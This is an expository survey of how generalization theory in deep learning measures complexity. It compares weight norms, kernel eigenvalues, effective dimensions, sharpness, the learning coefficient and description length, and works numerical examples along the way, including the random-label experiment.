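# Rival notions of complexity and simplicity in theories of generalization

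## What a complexity measure is asked to explain

Generalization in machine learning is how well a model performs on data it was not trained on. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the function gives the right answers on a collection of examples. Modern networks have so many weights that many different settings reproduce the training answers perfectly. Some of those settings are useless on new data, but training tends to find ones that work. A common explanation is that training favours "simple" solutions. Researchers have measured simplicity in several ways, including the size of the weights, the curvature around the solution and the number of bits needed to write the model down. It remains unsettled whether these measures capture one property or several.

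### Errors, gaps and a model with two weights

A model's training error is the share of its training examples that it gets wrong. Researchers estimate its error on new data with the test error, which is the share it gets wrong in a test set held back from training. The generalization gap is the error on new data minus the training error. A model can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. A program that picks one of ten classes at random is wrong about 90% of the time on both sets, so its gap is about zero. But when the training error is zero, the gap equals the error on new data.

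Training reduces the loss, a graded version of the error that falls as predictions approach the right answers. For example, suppose the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has a single training example, with input (1, 1) and answer 2, and the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Any two weights that sum to 2 make the loss zero and give an interpolating model, one that fits its training data perfectly. The model is overparameterized, meaning it has more weights than training examples. The weight pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0) both fit the example, but on the new input (1, 0) they predict 1 and 2, respectively.

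Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weights in small steps in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Networks mostly use a stochastic version, SGD, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. In the two-weight model, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so a run from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1) and a run from (1, −1) ends at (2, 0). Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. With a penalty of 0.05(w₁² + w₂²), the minimum is at about (0.95, 0.95), slightly short of a perfect fit.

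The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes local curvature. Here its entries are all 1 and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so the loss rises when both weights increase by the same amount and stays flat when one increases and the other decreases by the same amount. According to a review by Huang and Deng (2027), *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, trained deep networks show a similar split, with a few large eigenvalues and many near zero.

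The solution (1, 1) has the smallest sum of squared weights. Preferring small weights therefore gives the right model if the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, but the wrong one if the true rule is y = 2x₁. The training example can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

### The random-label experiment

The older theory of generalization measured the capacity of a whole class of functions, namely all those an architecture can compute under some setting of its weights. The best-known measure, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way, using two labels. If it is finite, then with enough examples the training error is close to the true error for every function in the class, including whichever one training returns. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) reports that for networks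 built from ReLU units, which output max(z, 0), the VC dimension grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers, so in practice measuring capacity meant counting weights.

One experiment did more than any other to discredit that approach. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with one drawn at random, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They then trained standard image networks with the same settings as before. Training still succeeded and took longer only by a small constant factor, although one would expect it to stall or slow down badly with no pattern left to learn.

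| Network (no weight decay or image cropping) | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

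On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, an Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without retuning. As the experimenters corrupted a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. The networks also fitted images made of random noise.

Inception's gap went from 14 percentage points to 90 while its architecture, number of weights and training procedure stayed the same. A quantity that depends only on those things, such as the weight count or the VC dimension, has the same value in both runs and so cannot explain the difference. Rademacher complexity, another capacity measure, is the average success of the best function in the class at matching random labels, which is nearly what the experiment tested. It comes out close to its maximum, where the resulting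 bound is trivial. Uniform stability, which measures how far the result can shift when one training example changes, also fails because its definition ignores the labels. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) concludes that any non-trivial bound must depend on the dataset, and on more than its size. Weight counts do badly even on the true labels, where the three-layer network has slightly more weights than Inception but a gap more than three times as wide.

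Zhang and colleagues found that networks could generalize without weight decay and similar regularizers, which suggests that these don't fully explain generalization. Without image cropping, Inception scored 86.03% on CIFAR-10 with weight decay and 85.75% without it. On ImageNet, removing all the regularizers lowered accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. With weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks could still fit random CIFAR-10 labels, but Alexnet could not.

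They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, then gives each point a unit that switches on just before it. Going from left to right, each new unit affects only its own point and later ones, so one can choose its output weight to correct the answer there without changing the earlier answers. For CIFAR-10, cropped as in the experiment to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as Inception had.

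Later work measures memorization in bits. A random choice among ten classes carries about 3.3 bits, so the 50,000 random labels carry about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per Inception weight. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that transformers, the architecture behind large language models, can store 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight when trained on synthetic sequences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.78 bits per weight for a family of small transformers. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier measurements of 2 bits per weight when training showed each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it showed each fact 100 times. Capacity per weight clearly depends on the model and the training, and the comparison with image networks is rough, but random CIFAR-10 labels appear to need much less capacity than a network has.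 *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that large transformers can store a random binary sequence after one presentation. Limited capacity to memorize therefore does not explain why networks generalize.

### One model instead of a class

The two Inception runs had different labels and produced different trained weights. Researchers therefore turned to numbers they could compute for a single trained network. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) defines a complexity measure as a quantity that may depend on the model, the training process and the training data, but not on held-out data. A lower value should go with a smaller generalization gap.

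The complexity of a class differs from the complexity of one model. Suppose a class has just two members, each a table of a million random yes-or-no answers. Either table takes about a million bits to write down, but the class has a VC dimension of at most 1, because two functions cannot realize all four labelings of two points. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, cite a reverse case, the sine curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter but an infinite VC dimension. Neyshabur and colleagues connect the two kinds of complexity by taking a measure on individual models, collecting all the models that score no higher than the trained one, and asking for the capacity of that smaller class. There is philosophical dispute over how much this connection can show.

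Six notions of simplicity dominate the literature:

- A parameter norm measures the size of the weights, for instance by the square root of the sum of their squares.
- An effective dimension counts the directions that the data pin down, and it has several definitions that give different counts.
- A kernel eigenspectrum is the list of eigenvalues of a similarity function between inputs, in which large values mark patterns that the method learns from few examples.
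- Sharpness is how fast the loss rises when someone perturbs the weights, and its opposite is flatness.
- The learning coefficient, written λ, is the exponent that says how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the allowed excess loss goes to zero.
- A description length is the number of bits it takes to state a model, or a model together with the data it encodes, in an agreed code.

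Complexity measures differ in what they are computed from. A norm depends only on the weights. The eigenvalues of a kernel fixed in advance depend only on the inputs, so they are identical for true and random labels. On their own they therefore fail the random-label test, and a theory built on them must also include how well the labels line up with the easily learned patterns.

### Four uses, and why they come apart

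The most demanding use of a measure is to prove that, with high probability, the generalization gap is no larger than some function of the measure. Even a correctly proved bound is empty if it exceeds 100%, because no error rate can be that high. In 2019 Jiang and colleagues judged almost all existing bounds to be empty on current deep-learning tasks. Tighter bounds have followed, but a bound can be tight without explaining why a network generalizes. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, analyzed a leading bound based on compressing the network. They found that its complexity term barely changed as the training set grew, and that the compressed network's training errors accounted for most of the bound.

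A weaker requirement is that a measure rank models by their generalization gap, with higher values for larger gaps. Researchers usually score the ranking with Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of model pairs that the measure and the gap put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, and computing it requires no theorem.

A measure may also have to reflect the difficulty of a dataset. The same network makes more mistakes on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Zhang and Louis computed a well-regarded measure that combines weight size with tolerance to noise in the weights. It was steadier than many rivals when training settings changed, but it gave nearly identical values for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a third dataset. Their alternative, based on the probability that random weights fit the training data, orders the three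 correctly. By construction, it does not depend on the choice of optimizer, so it cannot rank two networks that differ only in that choice.

The last use is to guide training, by adding the measure to the loss as a penalty. Weight decay does this with the norm and often helps. But Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, point out that a measure can work well as a penalty and still explain generalization poorly, since multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten in a ReLU network changes the norm but not the function. A penalty that has no effect is also hard to interpret because, as Jiang and colleagues note, gradient descent may already keep the quantity low without it.

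How much each failure matters depends on what the theory is used for. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) lists seven requirements for a theory of generalization and remarks that someone choosing an architecture will weigh them differently from someone deciding how much data to collect. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) sets its own criteria and finds no known bound that meets them all. Some bounds even grow with the size of the training set.

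### When two measures are one quantity

A measure can succeed at one task and fail at another, so two measures that both "work" may be measuring different things. Four tests give evidence about whether they are.

One way to compare two complexity measures is to check whether a formula converts one into the other. The norm and its square pass this test trivially, and Neyshabur and colleagues treat any monotone transformation of a measure as the same notion of complexity. Curvature and norm fail it in the two-weight model, because the Hessian is the same at every solution while the norm can take any value from √2 up. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about the Hessian for linear models in general. Two measures that fail the test may still be related on the weights that training reaches, since a formula has to hold for all weights.

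Two measures may rank trained networks in the same order even if no formula connects them. Their agreement depends on which networks are compared, however, and can have a common cause. If deeper networks happen to score higher on both measures, the rankings will match across depths even if the measures are unrelated among networks of the same depth.

Two complexity measures can also be compared by whether they respond alike when someone changes the training, such as by raising the weight decay or switching the optimizer. This gives stronger evidence than ranking existing networks, because the experimenter chooses what varies. The most informative experiments directly change only one measure and check whether the other changes too.

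One way to compare two complexity measures is to check whether the second improves a prediction of the generalization gap once the first is known. Cheng and colleagues ran this test on sharpness and several norms by fitting the gap as a weighted sum of one sharpness measure and one norm. A second measure that adds nothing is not necessarily equivalent to the first, since a column of random numbers would add nothing either. Most of these quantities are also estimates in large networks, and two noisy estimates of the same quantity predict better together than either does alone, so extra predictive power points to a second property only when it exceeds what estimation error would produce.

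## Parameter norms, kernel eigenvalues and effective dimension

Parameter norms, kernel eigenvalues and effective dimensions all come from linear models, where we can compute each by hand and check whether a formula converts one into another. The comparison is harder for neural networks, because many weight settings can give the same function and training can change the features a network computes.

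### Norms of the weights

The ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, ignores how the layers combine, so theorists also use two measures that account for this. The first is the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen a vector. The second is the path norm, which is computed from the product of the weights along each path from an input to an output. The sum of the absolute values of these products is the ℓ1 path norm, and the square root of the sum of their squares is the ℓ2 path norm.

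For example, the network f(x) = max(2x₁, 0) + 3·max(x₂, 0) has two hidden units. Its nonzero input weights are 2 and 1, and its output weights are 1 and 3, so its ℓ2 norm is √15, or about 3.9. The first layer can lengthen a vector by at most a factor of 2 and the second by at most √10, and the product of these factors is about 6.3. Multiplying the weights along each of the two paths from input to output gives 2 and 3, so the ℓ1 path norm is 5 and the ℓ2 path norm is √13, or about 3.6.

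Theorists expected norms to control the generalization gap because they do so in linear models. If the inputs and weights have bounded length, the capacity of a linear model is bounded, however many weights it has. For ReLU networks, Neyshabur and colleagues list capacity bounds based on each norm. The ℓ2 bound takes four times the sum of squared weights in each layer and multiplies these values together. Neither this bound nor the ℓ1 path norm bound includes the number of units, but the bounds for the ℓ2 path norm and the spectral norms include the width of each layer. In a ten-layer network, the factors of four in the ℓ2 bound alone multiply to about a million, so these bounds are more useful for comparing networks than for estimating an error rate.

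ReLU units never increase the distance between two inputs, so the product of spectral norms also caps how fast the output can change as the input changes. A low cap seems to exclude functions that change sharply between neighbouring examples. That argument is weak by itself, because the capacity of the class of functions with a given cap grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The path norm has the advantage of staying the same when ReLU layers are rescaled in a way that changes the ℓ2 norm but not the function.

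A classifier's norm means little unless it is compared with the size of the outputs, because halving the output weights halves every score without changing any predicted label. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore divide the norm by the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. This step is necessary with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, because larger outputs still reduce the loss after the training error reaches zero, so the norm keeps growing. Its final value mostly reflects when training stopped.

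With that correction, norms do well on the random-label test, which weight counts fail. Neyshabur and colleagues trained an image network on subsets of CIFAR-10 of increasing size, with true labels and with random ones. They used the 5th-percentile margin among the training examples, so that a few odd images could not determine it. All four measures were higher for random labels, and the difference widened as the training set grew. The difference was clearest for the ℓ2 norm and the ℓ2 path norm.

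This comparison is between extremes, and norms have a poorer record in large sweeps over ordinary networks. Zhang (2025), in *Towards a better understanding of generalization measures in deep learning*, argues that changing the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule can alter weight sizes without much effect on what the network computes. The thesis also derives formulas for how a family of norms changes with the amount of data in overparameterized linear regression. Even in this setting, norms that look interchangeable can diverge from one another as the training set grows, so "the norm" of a model can mean several different quantities.

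### Kernels and their eigenvalues

A kernel K(x, x′) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. Every valid kernel is also the dot product of two lists of features, one for each input and possibly infinitely long, so kernel regression is a linear model in those features. Kernel ridge regression chooses the function f that minimizes the sum of squared training errors plus α‖f‖², where α is a positive number called the ridge and ‖f‖² is the smallest sum of squared feature weights that produces f. As the ridge goes to zero, the solution approaches the smallest-norm function that fits the training data exactly.

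Suppose two training inputs each have similarity 1 to themselves and 0.6 to each other. These similarities form a 2×2 kernel matrix whose eigenvectors are the label patterns "both the same" and "opposite", with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. Fitting either pattern exactly, when scaled to length 1, requires a squared norm of one over its eigenvalue, which is 0.625 for equal labels and 2.5 for opposite ones. Giving opposite answers to these similar inputs therefore requires four times the squared norm of giving equal answers.

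The same idea extends from a few training inputs to the whole distribution they come from. A function φ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ if averaging K(x, x′)φ(x′) over all inputs x′ gives λφ(x). (The learning coefficient, also written λ, is unrelated.) For inputs spread evenly around a circle and a kernel that depends only on the angle between them, the eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves, and with common smooth kernels the low-frequency waves have the largest eigenvalues. A target function written as a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients vᵢ has squared norm Σ vᵢ²/λᵢ, so the norm depends on the function's coefficients as well as the kernel's eigenvalues.

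Kernels matter for neural networks because, in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, gradient descent on the squared loss brings a suitably initialized network to the same function as kernel regression with zero ridge. As the layers widen, each weight moves less during training. The kernel is the neural tangent kernel, the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at two inputs, computed before training. Huang and Deng describe this as a "lazy" regime, in which the network's features hardly change.

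### The learning-curve formula

A learning curve shows how the expected test error changes as the number of training examples n increases. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, used the replica method from statistical physics to derive a formula for the learning curve of kernel regression. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, used simpler algebra to reach an equivalent formula that is easier to read and has four steps.

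The first is to find the effective ridge κ, the positive number that solves

n = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + α/κ.

More examples make κ smaller. Each eigenfunction then has a learnability

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ),

which is the average fraction of that component that the fit recovers. It is near 1 when the eigenvalue is far above κ and near 0 when it is far below. Next comes an overfitting factor,

E₀ = n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²),

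which is always above 1 and says how much the accidents of one training set inflate the error. Finally,

test error = E₀ × (Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. The sum is the part of the target that the fit misses on average.

Suppose the kernel has three nonzero eigenvalues, 4, 1 and 1/4, and there are two examples and a ridge of 0.5. Then κ = 1 solves the first equation, because 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2. The learnabilities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the overfitting factor is 2/(2 − 0.93), or about 1.87. For a noiseless target of unit size, the predicted test error is 0.07 if the target is the eigenfunction with eigenvalue 4, 0.47 for eigenvalue 1 and 1.20 for eigenvalue 1/4. Predicting zero everywhere, as the method would with no data, gives an error of 1, so training on two examples increases the predicted error on the hardest target. Two examples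 are too few to trust the approximation, but the same effect occurs with realistic spectra. Simon and colleagues attribute it to the method fitting a hard component as if it were an easier one.

They also proved, without approximation, that with zero ridge the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions add up to n, the number of examples. With a positive ridge they add up to less, as in the example, where they total 1.5 and the ridge accounts for the remaining 0.5. Raising one eigenvalue can therefore help its own eigenfunction only at the expense of the others, so no kernel can learn every function well.

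A function with a short definition may not be simple for a kernel, because the simple functions for a kernel are those with large eigenvalues. Parity, the question of whether a string of d bits contains an odd or even number of ones, is one such function. Simon and colleagues showed that, for odd d, any kernel that depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them, when trained on n examples, has an error on parity of at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))² times that of predicting zero. With 21 bits and 100,000 examples, the bound is still 82% of that error.

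A rougher version of the formula is often enough. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) approximates the error after n examples as the part of the target that lies beyond the first n eigenfunctions, ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest. Canatar and colleagues call the fit between the target and the eigenvalues "task-model alignment" and measure it by the share of the target that lies in the top eigenfunctions.

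Their digit experiment shows why the spectrum alone is not enough to predict how fast the error falls as training examples are added. They used the tangent kernel of a two-layer network for two tasks, separating handwritten 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were very similar in both tasks, but the labels for 0 and 1 were concentrated more heavily in the top eigenfunctions, and the error on that task fell faster. They found the same pattern when they compared MNIST with CIFAR-10 under a Gaussian kernel, which scores similarity by distance.

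### How well the formula predicts measured error

For kernel regression, theory and experiment agree very well. Canatar and colleagues' predictions closely matched the measured learning curves on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including the rise and fall of the error when they added noise to the labels. Simon and colleagues tested the theory on circles, spheres, strings of bits and two-class versions of both image sets. Neither derivation is fully rigorous for real data. The simpler one replaces the kernel's features with independent Gaussian variables that have the same statistics, and the evidence for this approximation is that its predictions are accurate.

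This success is more explanatory than predictive, because using the formula requires knowing the eigenfunctions and the target's coefficients over the whole input distribution, which a training set reveals only in part. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, reduced this requirement by approximating the eigenfunctions with polynomials in the data's principal components, the independent directions along which the inputs vary. Each polynomial's eigenvalue is the product of its components' variances, multiplied by a constant that depends on its degree. For instance, if two components have variances 0.5 and 0.1, the square of the first has an eigenvalue of 0.25 times the constant and the product of the two has 0.05 times the constant, so the kernel learns the square first.

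With this approximation, they predicted learning curves on ImageNet, a large version of CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs from the covariance of the data and a polynomial decomposition of the target, without having to build a kernel matrix. They proved the approximation for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. On real data, they found that it requires a kernel that is wide compared with the spread of the data, data that are close enough to Gaussian and, for some kernels, data that vary in many directions. Agreement was worse for simpler data, declining from CIFAR to house numbers to MNIST to tabular data.

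Networks follow the formula as long as they behave like their kernels. Simon and colleagues found good agreement for four-hidden-layer networks 500 units wide, and in one experiment even at a width of 20. They also used kernel regression to reproduce the known finding that image networks' test error early in training hardly depends on the size of the training set. The kernel version used a different dataset, so the two results match only in shape. Canatar and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units on a simple linear target. It departed from the kernel prediction once the training set was large, which they attribute to the network's finite width.

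A larger discrepancy appears when a network learns its own features. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) compared trained networks with regression on their own tangent kernels. Some targets were staircase functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each term multiplies the previous, easier-to-learn term by a new variable. Others depended on only a few directions in the input. On both, the networks outperformed their kernels by orders of magnitude after about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, a residual network and its kernel had similar learning curves up to about 10,000 examples. The size of the discrepancy therefore depends on the task and the amount of data.

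The original kernel spectrum can still partly predict how fast a network learns during feature learning. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks, set up so that their features would change, on one polynomial target at a time with a constant supply of fresh data. The time to reach a low error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the predicted kernel eigenvalue. This does not contradict the staircase results, which compare numbers of examples rather than training times and use targets whose easy terms help the network find the hard ones.

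Göring and colleagues found that how much the kernel changes during training does not measure the benefit of learning features. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the tangent kernel changed in much the same way for true and shuffled labels. On staircase functions, they initially saw a difference at around 3,000 examples, but it disappeared when they multiplied the network's output by 100, even though the test error stayed nearly the same.

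### Several ways to count dimensions

The oldest effective dimension in common use is the ridge count,

Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α).

The sum roughly counts the eigenvalues above the ridge, since those far above it add nearly 1 and those far below add nearly 0. Statisticians have used it since the 1970s as a measure of "effective degrees of freedom", and it appears in the formula for the expected generalization gap of regularized linear models. The learnabilities in the learning-curve formula have the same form, with κ in place of α. Their sum therefore roughly counts the eigenvalues above κ, which depends partly on the amount of data.

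Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived a proposal from the early 1990s to apply the same count to the eigenvalues of the Hessian. In the two-weight model with one example, those eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The weight decay used there corresponds to a ridge of 0.1, so the count is 2/2.1, or 0.95. Weight decay shrank the solution by the same factor, from (1, 1) to (0.95, 0.95). For linear models with squared loss, the Hessian and the kernel matrix have the same nonzero eigenvalues up to a constant factor, and the counts agree when one scales the ridge to match. In a nonlinear network, the Hessian has an extra term from the network's own curvature, and the Hessian depends on where training ended.

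Maddox and colleagues used a small classifier with 2,181 weights and 1,000 training points to illustrate what a parameter count leaves out. When they moved the weights a distance of about 10 along the 500 directions of lowest curvature, every point kept its label. A move of 0.1 along the three directions of highest curvature visibly changed the boundary between the classes. This suggests that most of the weights could vary a good deal without changing the function.

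They then trained residual networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Among those with a low training loss, the Hessian count had a correlation of 0.94 with the generalization gap, compared with 0.53 for the path norm. But the logarithm of the path norm reached 0.93, and in a second group of networks, which varied in depth as well as width, the log path norm had a correlation of 0.96 and the Hessian count 0.91. Taking a logarithm doesn't change how the norm ranks the networks, so the path norm scored poorly at first because its relationship with the gap was not linear, and the Hessian count's advantage mostly disappears. The count also changes under reparameterization, which is why Maddox and colleagues compare only networks with the same parameterization.

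*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) proves a generalization bound using a more recent version of effective dimension. It multiplies the covariance matrix of the output's gradients at the trained weights by the inverse of the regularized Hessian, and defines the dimension as the trace of the square of that product. In a linear model this reduces to Σ (λᵢ/(λᵢ + α))², so an eigenvalue equal to the ridge α adds 1/4 to the dimension, compared with 1/2 in the ridge count. If the label noise has variance 1, the expected generalization gap is at most √(8RD/n) + 2D/n, where D is the expected dimension, R is the expected training loss and n is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, a dimension of 10 and a loss of 0.5, the bound is 0.22.

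The theorem covers squared loss on test data that have the same inputs as the training data but new noise. It also assumes that the fitted predictions respond smoothly to changes in the answers. The theorem extends the kernel theory by using the trained network's features. In the paper's experiments, the linear version of the count was much lower after training than at initialization, so a count made before training would have overstated the trained network's complexity.

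Effective ranks answer a different question, namely when a model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, put the eigenvalues of the input covariance in descending order, set aside the k largest, and define two ranks for the rest:

rₖ = (Σ λᵢ)/λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σ λᵢ)²/Σ λᵢ², with all sums over i > k.

The effective ranks rₖ and Rₖ both equal the number of eigenvalues after the first k if those are all the same, and both are smaller if a few dominate. The spectrum is split at the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a constant times n. Fitting noise then adds error of (k/n + n/Rₖ) times the noise variance, up to constant factors. A high effective rank in the tail helps because it spreads the noise over many directions that hardly affect predictions, whereas a low ridge count usually indicates a simple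 model.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten eigenvalues of 1 and 100,000 eigenvalues of 0.0001. With k = 10, the tail has effective rank 100,000, and the damage from overfitting is about 10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000, or 2%. The learning-curve formula with zero ridge gives the same result, with κ = 0.01 and an overfitting factor of 1.02. With exactly 1,000 equal eigenvalues instead, the factor would be infinite. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) generalizes the connection by bounding the overfitting factor in terms of effective ranks.

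When the spectrum is fixed and infinite, harmless interpolation of this kind is sensitive to how fast the eigenvalues fall. Bartlett and colleagues showed that eigenvalues proportional to 1/(k·ln²(k + 1)) allow it, while eigenvalues proportional to 1/k² fall too fast. Harmless interpolation is much easier to obtain when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

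### One spectrum, several numbers

Suppose a kernel matrix on three training inputs has eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1/4. With a ridge of 1, its ridge count is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.5, whatever the labels are, and the squared version is 0.64 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.93. With no eigenvalues set aside, the same matrix has effective ranks r₀ = 1.31 and R₀ = 1.62, and its ordinary rank is 3. If the ridge falls to 0.1, the ridge count rises to 2.6, but the three ranks do not change.

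The norm, by contrast, depends on the labels. The table takes a label vector of length 1 along each eigenvector in turn.

| Eigenvalue | Share of ridge count | Squared norm of exact fit | Squared error of ridge fit | Squared norm of ridge fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

An exact fit along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1/4 needs sixteen times the squared norm of one along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. Ridge regression reproduces only 20% of the labels along the first eigenvector and 80% along the second, which happens to give both fits a squared norm of 0.16. The two fits are therefore equally simple by norm, although the first misses 64% of the squared size of its labels and the second only 4%. Error plus squared norm, the quantity that ridge regression minimizes, does distinguish them, since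 it is 0.80 for the first fit and 0.20 for the second. The same sum appears in a code length for the labels.

The spectrum depends on the method and the inputs, an effective dimension such as the ridge count also depends on a threshold, and the norm depends on the particular fitted function. The norm can't be computed from the spectrum or the ridge count alone, because changing the labels can change the norm while leaving both fixed. In a network that learns features, however, the labels help shape the trained kernel and the Hessian, so any dimension computed from either after training also depends on the labels.

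## Sharpness, the learning coefficient and description length

The Hessian count is based on the idea that a direction matters little if the weights can move far along it without raising the loss. Sharpness and the learning coefficient are different measures of how freely the weights can move in this way. A description length expresses this freedom in bits, because weights that can vary a lot take fewer digits to specify.

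### Three definitions of sharpness

One definition of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss, which is the curvature in the most curved direction. Another is the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues and so adds up the curvature in all directions. A third, which needs no derivatives, is the rise in the loss when the weights move a fixed distance, either in the worst direction or on average over random ones. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a model by minimizing the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights.

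For very small moves, the finite-distance definition reduces to the other two. At a minimum of the loss, the worst rise within distance ρ is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) notes that adding random noise of variance σ² to every weight raises the loss by about ½σ² times the trace on average. In the two-weight model with loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so the worst rise is ρ² and the average rise is σ².

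Different definitions of sharpness can rank the same two minima in opposite orders. Suppose the Hessian at one minimum has one eigenvalue of 10 and 99 of 0, and the Hessian at another has 100 eigenvalues of 1. The first minimum is ten times sharper by largest eigenvalue, but the second is ten times sharper by trace.

Which of two minima counts as sharper can also depend on the distance chosen. The loss w₁⁴w₂⁴ has a Hessian of zero at the origin, so it is flat by either eigenvalue measure. Within distance 1 of the origin it rises by at most 1/16, compared with 1 for the bowl w₁² + w₂². Within distance 2 it rises by as much as 16, compared with 4 for the bowl.

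### Flat minima and precision

In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) gave a reason to expect flatter minima to generalize better. If the loss hardly changes over a large region of weights, we can round the weights coarsely and so describe the network in fewer bits. A model with a shorter description has less room to memorize chance details of its training set.

Suppose a single weight lies between −1 and 1, the loss is a·w², and the receiver will accept any weight whose loss is at most ε. The acceptable weights form an interval of width 2√(ε/a), which is a fraction √(ε/a) of the range. Specifying this interval takes ½·log₂(a/ε) bits, or 4 bits when a = 1 and ε = 1/256. Each fourfold increase in curvature adds one bit, and a weight that has no effect on the loss requires no bits.

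With d weights and a Hessian with no zero eigenvalues, the same reasoning gives (d/2)·log₂(1/ε) bits, plus half the base-2 logarithm of the product of the eigenvalues, plus a constant. The second term reflects how flat the minimum is. If any eigenvalue is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity and the formula breaks down. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the classical theory's assumption that different weights always give different models, although in neural networks they often give the same one.

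### The volume law

One can still ask how much of the weight space is acceptable. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. Singular learning theory, Watanabe's theory of models in which many weight settings give the same function, shows that as ε goes to zero

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which is always a rational number. The multiplicity m is a positive integer and contributes a slowly growing correction, which disappears when m = 1. The law holds for any analytic loss, roughly one that equals its power series near each point.

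Three losses on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1 show how this works.

- For w₁² + w₂², the acceptable weights form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1.
- For w₁², the second weight is free. The acceptable weights form a strip of area 4√ε, so λ = 1/2.
- For w₁⁴w₂⁴, the loss is zero along both axes, and the acceptable weights form a cross with a thickened centre. Its area is 4ε^(1/4)·(1 + ¼·log 1/ε), so λ = 1/4 and m = 2.

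If the loss is a product of powers of separate weights, λ is one over the largest power, and m is the number of weights raised to that power. In w₁²w₂⁴, the largest power is 4 and only w₂ is raised to it, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

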